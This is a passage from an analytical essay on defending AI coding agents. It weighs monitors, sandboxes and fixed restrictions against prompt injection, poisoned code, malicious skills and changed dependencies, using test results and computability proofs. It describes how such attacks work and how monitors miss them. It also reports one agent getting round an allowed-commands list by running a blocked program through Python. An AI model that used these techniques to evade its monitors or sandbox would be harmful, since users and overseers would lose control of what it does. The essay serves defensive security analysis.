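This method suits payments unusually well because several independent records contain the right account number. A test script has no second record of its purpose. Packages are closer to payments, since a monitor could compare the versions in the registry with the releases in the project's public repository. For LiteLLM 1.82.8, that comparison would have shown that the version had no matching release, which a second model could not have learned from reading the same install command.

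Anthropic's monitor also missed fewer of Apollo Research's attacks once it had more facts about the repository and new rules on data. The agent might have improved with the same help, so this doesn't show that the monitor was a better judge.

### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic also commissioned a test of agents with and without their monitors. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. It ran each scenario ten times, for 720 attempts per model and setting. An attack counted as successful if it led to an action that would have done the user irreversible harm outside the test, such as stealing sensitive data or committing financial fraud.

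| Acting agent | Attack success without the monitor | Attack success with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% (137 of 720) | 5.83% (42 of 720) |
| Recent Claude models in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 for each of three models |

With Auto-review on, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 70% less often. The monitor may not account for the whole drop, because the setting without it, Full Access, also removes Codex's sandbox. The Claude comparison has a similar problem, because auto mode's scan for injected text helps the agent as well.

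Attack success depended more on which agent was acting than on whether it had a monitor. Attacks succeeded far less often against recent Claude models with no monitor than against GPT-5.6 Sol with one. A monitor can only block a bad action that the agent proposes, and these Claude models almost never proposed one.

For the same reason, the Claude results provide little evidence about auto mode's monitor. At a success rate of 0.09%, 720 attempts would produce fewer than one success on average. If the attempts were independent and that rate applied to each of the three models, a monitor that did nothing would still get a perfect score about half the time with any one model and about one time in seven with all three.

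The zero is also less precise than 720 attempts would suggest. If all the attempts were independent, it would rule out a true success rate above about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But each scenario ran ten times, and an attack that fails once will often fail again for the same reason. If the repeats added no information, the test would amount to 72 attempts, and the zero would rule out only rates above about 4%. The right limit lies between the two. It applies only to attacks like those in the test, a caution Zanolini also gives about similar zeros.

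Some details of the set-up also affect the comparison between companies. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. This could have made them more effective against other Claude models, or less effective if Anthropic had since fixed the weaknesses the attacks exploited. Both products used browser tools that Trajectory Labs had built, without the protections in the companies' own browser extensions, and the OpenAI model was more vulnerable on browser tasks. The test predates the newer version of Auto-review.

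### Why injection is a different test

A monitor can often catch a prompt injection by comparing the agent's command with the user's request. That comparison doesn't help when the command the user requested runs hostile code, such as a poisoned test suite.

Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about the security of AI agents, asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results and gave an example of a possible attack. A package's instructions tell the agent to fetch files with a malicious helper tool before it runs the tests. Every step looks like ordinary preparation, and Willison wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against this. He did accept that auto mode is better than asking people to approve every action.

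Three weeks later, Willison (2026) described a report by Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who specialises in prompt injection. Rehberger said he could get hostile code to run in Claude Code, with Opus 5 and auto mode on, in 80% of attempts. Willison at first treated this as prompt injection, then agreed with a reader that it wasn't, because the model never followed an attacker's instructions. Trajectory Labs' zero and Rehberger's 80% therefore don't conflict, since they measure different attacks. Rehberger's attack is closer to the problem of judging code.

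In a few of Rehberger's runs, the agent did better than the monitor. The agent noticed that malware was running and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. The agent probably found the evidence in tool output, which the monitor doesn't see. Without that evidence, a command to kill a process could easily look like unexplained damage.

### What the agent knows and the monitor doesn't

The best argument for relying on the acting agent is that it may have read files the monitor never sees, as Rehberger's runs illustrate. In one run by Zhu and colleagues, an agent working on the Java project mybatis-plus opened the build file, recognised code that would send data out and removed it. A monitor like auto mode's would have had to judge the build command without seeing that file.

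The agent doesn't always use this advantage. When the researchers gave it a vaguer version of the request, full of typos, it read the same file and concluded that Java was missing. It then installed Java and ran the build, which sent the secret off the machine.

Reading the file also exposes the agent to whatever the attacker wrote there. OpenAI's monitor, Auto-review, may read the same text, while auto mode's monitor doesn't. Auto-review therefore probably shares more of its agent's mistakes than auto mode's monitor does, based on Zanolini's results, though nobody has measured this for code.

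### How many attacks both would miss

A harness can use both judges. The agent decides what to propose, and the monitor then approves or blocks it, so a harmful action runs only if both miss the danger. How often that happens depends on whether they miss the same dangers.

Suppose an agent misses 20% of harmful actions and a monitor misses 17%. The agent's rate is invented, and the monitor's is Anthropic's first figure for overeager actions. The table shows two possible results for 1,000 harmful actions.

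| | Independent errors | Fully overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misses | 200 | 200 |
| Monitor misses | 170 | 170 |
| Both miss | 34 (3.4%) | 170 (17%) |
| Share of the agent's misses that the monitor also misses | 17% | 85% |

If the errors are independent, 34 harmful actions run with the monitor, down from 200 without it. If the errors overlap fully, 170 still run, even though the monitor's miss rate is the same. The last row is therefore the most useful one for a developer who wants to know what a monitor adds.

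Anthropic's 17% is already close to that figure for overeager actions, because agents had proposed those actions in real sessions. The monitor caught 43 of the 52, so it didn't share most of the agents' mistakes. The overlap may be greater for actions that nobody noticed, which the sample leaves out. The Trajectory Labs results give a rougher estimate for injections. If about the same attacks got past GPT-5.6 Sol in both settings, Auto-review and the sandbox together let through about 31% of those attacks. There is no comparable figure for hostile repository code.

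False alarms combine differently, because either judge can stop a harmless action. An agent that wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions and a monitor that wrongly blocks 0.4% would together stop up to 1.4%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Most evidence on shared errors comes from exam-style questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models. When two models were both wrong on one set of multiple-choice questions, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random picks among the wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

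Kim and colleagues found that when one model judged another's answers, it tended to accept a wrong answer if it would have given the same one, which made weaker models look more accurate than they were. A monitor could approve an agent's mistake for the same reason.

The overlap calculation requires the rate at which both judges are wrong about the same action. The 60% doesn't give that rate, because it describes only questions that both models got wrong. When the only verdicts are "approve" and "block", two judges that are both wrong about an action always agree.

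Geirhos and colleagues proposed a measure called error consistency that comes closer, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built on it. It compares how often two models are right or wrong together with how often that would happen by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In the example above, the agent is right about 80% of harmful actions and the monitor about 83%. If their errors were independent, they would both be right or both be wrong 69.8% of the time, and the measure would be 0. If the agent also missed every action the monitor missed, that share would be 97%, and the measure would be about 0.90. It can't reach 1 here because the two miss rates differ.

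Goel and colleagues refined the measure to use the probabilities that models assign to each answer, and applied it to 130 models. More capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them, after allowing for accuracy. Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier. If the trend has continued, today's best models share more errors than the models studied. In that case, a monitor from another company may be less independent of the agent than expected.

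Shared errors also appear in forecasting and law. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, and the best single model 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote rejected right answers that only a minority of the models gave.

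An objection from either the agent or the monitor is enough to stop an action, so one correct objection can stop an action that a majority vote would wrongly allow. However, a false alarm from either one also stops a harmless action.

Studies of code suggest that models share some errors but not all. *QuiLL* (2025) found that models from different families detected largely the same vulnerabilities, and that no model detected certain others. One flaw in *Diverse LLMs vs. Vulnerabilities* (2025) required specialised knowledge of file systems, and ten models did not reach the agreement needed to flag it. But in *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025), some models often caught vulnerable code that others missed. A second model would help in those cases, but not with flaws that neither model knows enough to detect. As with the obfuscation tests, these results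 concern accidental flaws, and the overlap in what models miss may be larger or smaller when an author has deliberately hidden the harm.

Different models seem to share fewer false alarms than misses. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested models on security logs and found that most false alarms came from only one or two models. A harness could therefore remove many false alarms by asking a second model to confirm each block. But the second model would also clear some harmful actions that the first had caught, as auto mode's second stage does.

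## What reading code before it runs cannot settle

A second judge can catch some of what the first one misses, but both have to decide from what they can read before the code runs. Mathematicians have proved that no method of judging code this way is right about every program. In practice, an agent may also never receive the code's text, or the code may change after the agent has read it.

### Cohen's contradiction and Rice's theorem

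Fred Cohen, who pioneered the formal study of computer viruses in the 1980s, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself. Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, argued that no procedure can identify every virus by examining programs:

1. Suppose that somebody has a perfect detector. It accepts any program, always finishes, and correctly answers whether the program is a virus.
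2. Somebody else can then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the detector predicts.
3. If the detector answers "virus", the program infects nothing, so the answer was wrong.
4. If the detector answers "not a virus", the program infects another file, so the answer was wrong again.
5. The detector is wrong about this program either way, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

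The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice had already published a more general result, now called Rice's theorem, in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (1953). He proved that if some programs have a property and others lack it, and the property concerns what a program does rather than how it is written, no general method can decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, a simple search can check whether a file's text contains the word "password", but no method can correctly determine for every program whether running it will ever send a password to another machine.

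Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017), uses the halting problem to show that no detector can tell, for every program, whether it is harmful. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can determine whether any given program will eventually finish or run forever. Evans considers an arbitrary program with a harmful step added at the end. To keep the original part from doing harm, Evans redirects all its file changes to a temporary copy of the files and then discards the copy. The combined program is therefore harmful only if the original part finishes, so a perfect detector of harm would also reveal whether any program finishes, which is impossible.

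A language model runs on a computer, so the same limit applies to it. Its randomness doesn't help, because if a model were right more than half the time on every program, somebody could calculate its majority verdict and have a perfect detector. Trying the code out for a while doesn't help either, because a program can behave well during the trial and badly afterwards. Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, in *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (2006), put such trials in the same class as reading the code, as long as the trial ends with a verdict after a limited time.

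### What the proofs leave open

The proofs show that any judge that always gives an answer will be wrong about some programs, but not how many or whether anyone will ever encounter them. Evans points out that a detector could still be right nearly all the time. The miss rates of the classifiers, agents and monitors in earlier sections therefore reflect particular models and tests, and better models could lower them a lot.

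Evans also notes that the proofs assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real machine has a finite number of possible states, so in theory somebody could simulate a program until it either finished or repeated a state. This is hopeless in practice, because even 16 kilobytes of memory allow 2^131,072 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (Evans mistakenly gives 81).

Cohen drew the more practical conclusion that for any detector, there is a virus that can get past it, even though every virus can be caught by some detector. An attacker who knows how a detector works can keep changing the code until it passes, without having to write a program that does the opposite of what the detector predicts. This is a good reason to doubt that a detector's high score on known malware will last.

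The proofs also don't rule out refusing doubtful code. Hamlen and colleagues give the example of a rule that programs must eventually finish. No check can apply this rule exactly, but a check could accept only programs that finish within 100 steps. It would never accept a program that runs forever, though it would reject many that finish later. An agent could likewise refuse any script it can't show to be safe. All its mistakes would then be false alarms, and whether that is tolerable depends on how much ordinary code it refuses.

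An agent could know exactly what a program does and still not know its intent. *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) describes a program that asks the user's permission, then saves disk space by compressing other programs and attaching itself to them. It is a virus by Cohen's definition, but it does what the user agreed to. To judge it correctly, an agent would have to know that the user gave permission, which isn't in the code.

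### Code that escapes review or changes after it

An agent can run code it has never read. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with skills. At startup, the agent receives the name and description of every installed skill. When a skill seems relevant to a request, the agent reads its main instruction file. If the instructions call for a script that came with the skill, the agent runs it. Only the script's output, not its text, enters the model's context, the material the model uses to decide what to do next.

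In December 2025, the security research group Cato CTRL demonstrated an attack using a skill presented as a tool for creating GIF images. Its script downloaded and ran ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files, while returning normal-looking output to the agent. The agent never saw the script's text, so a model that was better at reading code would have made the same mistake. The agent could have opened the script first, and a harness could address this by requiring the agent to read a script before running it.

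Reading the script is still not enough if the code it depends on can change. Many scripts name a package without fixing its version, so the computer fetches whatever version is current when the script runs. The package's owner, or someone who has taken over the owner's account, can publish a harmful version weeks after a reviewer approved the script. The reviewer made no error, because the harmful code did not exist at the time. LiteLLM's users were exposed in this way in March 2026.

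A skill's instructions can also change after review if they refer the agent to a web page. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security published a skill whose own files were harmless but which sent agents to documentation on a site the researchers controlled. Every scanner that examined the skill found nothing wrong, because there was nothing harmful to find yet. After the skill passed review, the researchers changed the documentation and gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The same group scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, relied on outside instructions that somebody could change later.

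Li and colleagues trace part of the problem to the fact that a user approves a skill once and that approval also covers later versions. Skill authors could close the dependency gap with little effort by pinning the versions of the packages they use. Harnesses could also tie each approval to a digital fingerprint of the skill's files and require a new approval when the files change. Users would face more prompts, though, and the fingerprint would not have caught Air Security's change, because the skill's own files stayed the same.

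Discovering later that code is malicious doesn't undo the earlier approvals either. In one campaign in July 2026, a malicious skill reached more than 1.7 million installations. The hosting platforms removed it within twelve hours of learning about it, but installed copies stayed on users' machines because the skill format has no way to recall them.

### From what code means to what it can reach

Containment limits what running code can do, whether or not the code is well meant, usually with a sandbox. The user or an administrator decides which files the code can read or change, which addresses it can contact and whose credentials it can use. If a poisoned test file tries to send a password file out of a sandbox with no network access, the attempt fails even if the agent and the monitor both approved the tests. It would also fail if it came from a script that nobody read or a package that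 changed overnight.

Containment avoids the limit that Cohen and Rice found, because nobody has to predict what the program will do. Hamlen and colleagues consider a rule that a program must never write to the part of a disk from which the computer starts. No check can decide in advance, for every program, whether it will obey, but software that watches the program run can enforce the rule by stopping the program when it is about to write there. Similarly, the temporary files in Evans's proof prevent a program from infecting anything permanent, whether or not anyone knows that it is a virus.

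A sandbox can't prevent harm done with the access it allows. An agent that can edit the project can also destroy it, and so can any script the agent runs there. Stopping a program partway may leave half-finished changes that somebody has to undo.

To set a sandbox's limits well, a user has to know what the code needs, and skills don't have to declare this. An author can list the tools a skill should use, but Li and colleagues found that Claude Code takes account of the list while Anthropic's toolkit for building other agents ignores it. Without a reliable declaration, a user can't easily tell whether the sandbox allows more than the skill needs.

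Useful and harmful actions may also need the same access. Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested this in two sets of runs, one of 110 and one of 300, with a coding agent that had to upload a status report. A strict sandbox prevented all observable harm from the attacks, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless tasks in one set and 12 of 24 in the other. The researchers then let a program outside the sandbox send approved requests for the agent. The uploads worked again, but attackers could get secrets added to them. A filter that looked for complete lines from the secret file let all legitimate work through, but two attacks evaded it by sending only part of a line.

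These are small tests of a single model, so the rates may not hold elsewhere, but the difficulty they illustrate is general. Once the sandbox allows uploads to a service, a person or a program has to judge whether a particular upload should go there.

Changing the limits during a job can reduce the conflict. *Sandlock* (2026), which presents a sandbox for Linux, describes cutting off the network when a job moves from setup to running untrusted code. The agent could download packages during setup, then run the tests offline. This would stop a poisoned test file from sending anything out, but it wouldn't stop a package that attacks during installation, while the network is still available.

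### What restrictions cost in HarnessSecurity-Bench

Cohen concluded in 1987 that only isolation was provably safe against viruses, but that it was unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. Zhu and colleagues measured a modern version of this trade-off in *HarnessSecurity-Bench*, published in October 2026. They ran 2,500 trials on six coding agents, including Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, all using the model GLM-5.2. They compared results with each security setting on and off.

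Each trial had several automatic checks. Some tested whether the agent had met part of the user's request, and others tested whether a planted harmful effect had occurred. The percentages below are shares of these checks, not of trials.

| Setting | Attack success, off | Attack success, on | Task success, off | Task success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic approval | 29.2% | 95.6% | 77.1% | 95.4% |
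| Network isolation | 57.1% | 0.8% | 90.9% | 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% | 0.8% | 69.8% | 35.8% |
| List of allowed commands | 98.1% | 50.0% | 99.2% | 97.7% |
| List of blocked commands | 41.7% | 1.3% | 94.6% | 99.8% |
| Limits on file locations | 95.0% | 46.9% | 81.6% | 81.9% |

Each row has its own set of two to four tasks, so the rows don't rank the settings against one another.

In this experiment, automatic approval means the agent skips confirmation altogether, unlike in auto mode. With automatic approval off, a separate model, Qwen3.8-27B, answered the agents' permission requests, so 29.2% is the attack success rate with a monitor in place. The comparison shows the value of adding that monitor, but not whether it judged code better than the agent would have if asked.

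The monitor's effect varied widely between products. In Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, it held attack success to 3.3% while the agent passed 94.6% of the task checks. In Qwen Code, no attack succeeded, but task success was only 50%. In Codex, 81.7% of the attacks succeeded despite the monitor. The products probably differ in which actions they ask permission for.

Network isolation almost eliminated successful attacks, but task success fell by 24.5 percentage points. Nearly all of that loss came from steps that needed the network. The agents passed 437 of 480 checks on local code without isolation and 436 with it. In one task, the agent had to install packages from a registry, and the installation also secretly sent data to the attacker. Blocking the network stopped both the installation and the data transfer. Isolation would presumably work about as well with any other model, because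 it doesn't depend on the model detecting the attack.

Read-only mode, which prevents lasting changes, lowered task success by 34 points, mostly because the tasks required the agent to change something. Its security benefit is less certain, because attack success fell from 8.3% to 0.8% on only two tasks, or from 10 of 120 checks to 1.

More selective restrictions reduced task success much less, and blocking particular commands even raised it, partly because this stopped some attacks that had spoiled the agent's work by copying a secret key into its report. But the researchers designed both the attacks and the test settings, so their lists of restrictions may have fitted the attacks better than a user's own list would.

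An agent can also find a way around a selective rule. In one trial, Qwen Code's list of allowed commands stopped it from running a planted program directly. The agent then ran the same program through Python, which was on the list, and all three harmful effects occurred. The limits on file locations cut attack success from 100% to zero in Codex but left it at 97.5% in Claude Code.

### Fixed restrictions or a model's judgement

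The main argument for fixed restrictions is that persuasion cannot change them. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026), a survey, makes this case using CaMeL, a design in which the agent needs a temporary pass from an ordinary program before it can take any action with side effects. The survey concludes that a prompt injection cannot give the agent more power, because fixed code controls the permissions. The guarantee is strong if the rules are right, but a harmful action that the rules permit will still go through.

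Trębacz and colleagues accept that model judgement can't offer the same certainty. They describe Auto-review as a compromise that gives up predictability to handle a wider range of cases.

They also argue that restrictions can make users less safe. In Codex's default mode, routine network requests and simple Python scripts often have to wait for approval, which can make long unattended sessions impossible. Some users therefore switch to Full Access, which removes both the sandbox and the prompts. Others write rules that allow too much. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users allowed every command beginning with "python", and one had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

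Anthropic has measured the same tendency in Claude Code. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point switched them off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands. For rules that users had written by June 2026, Anthropic reports figures of 5% for those allowing any shell command and another 43% for those allowing any program run through an interpreter such as Python. It isn't clear whether these are percentages of all active command-line users, which would mean that about half of them had a rule this broad, or only of those who had written a rule, which would mean that about a quarter of all users did.

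The 62% makes the loss of protection look larger than it is, because it includes anyone who chose "don't ask again" once, perhaps for a harmless command. The 25% is more worrying, though some of those sessions may have run on disposable machines where little could go wrong. Both companies had a reason to publish this evidence, since each was promoting a monitor as the solution.

Most of the evidence is about approval prompts, not sandboxes. It shows that people tire of approving commands, but most commands can run without approval in a sandbox that allows ordinary work, as OpenAI's sample of 10,000 actions showed. Users may object much less to a restriction they seldom notice than to one that stops them every few minutes, but neither company reports how often people remove a sandbox that isn't interrupting them.

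Many users may not have a sandbox to remove. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, found that in July Claude Code's sandbox was off unless the user enabled it, and that OpenCode had none. *SideKernel* (2026) reports, on evidence it describes as anecdotal, that most people who use coding agents don't run a sandbox. Zhu and colleagues looked at 40 products and could confirm 205 security features, of which 109 were off by default.

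Fixed restrictions and model judgement can also work together. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company combines them for its own staff. Administrators require Codex to run in a sandbox, and employees can't override this. The network policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. Auto-review then judges only the requests that go beyond these limits. OpenAI doesn't report how many harmful actions get past the combined system, or how much useful work it prevents.
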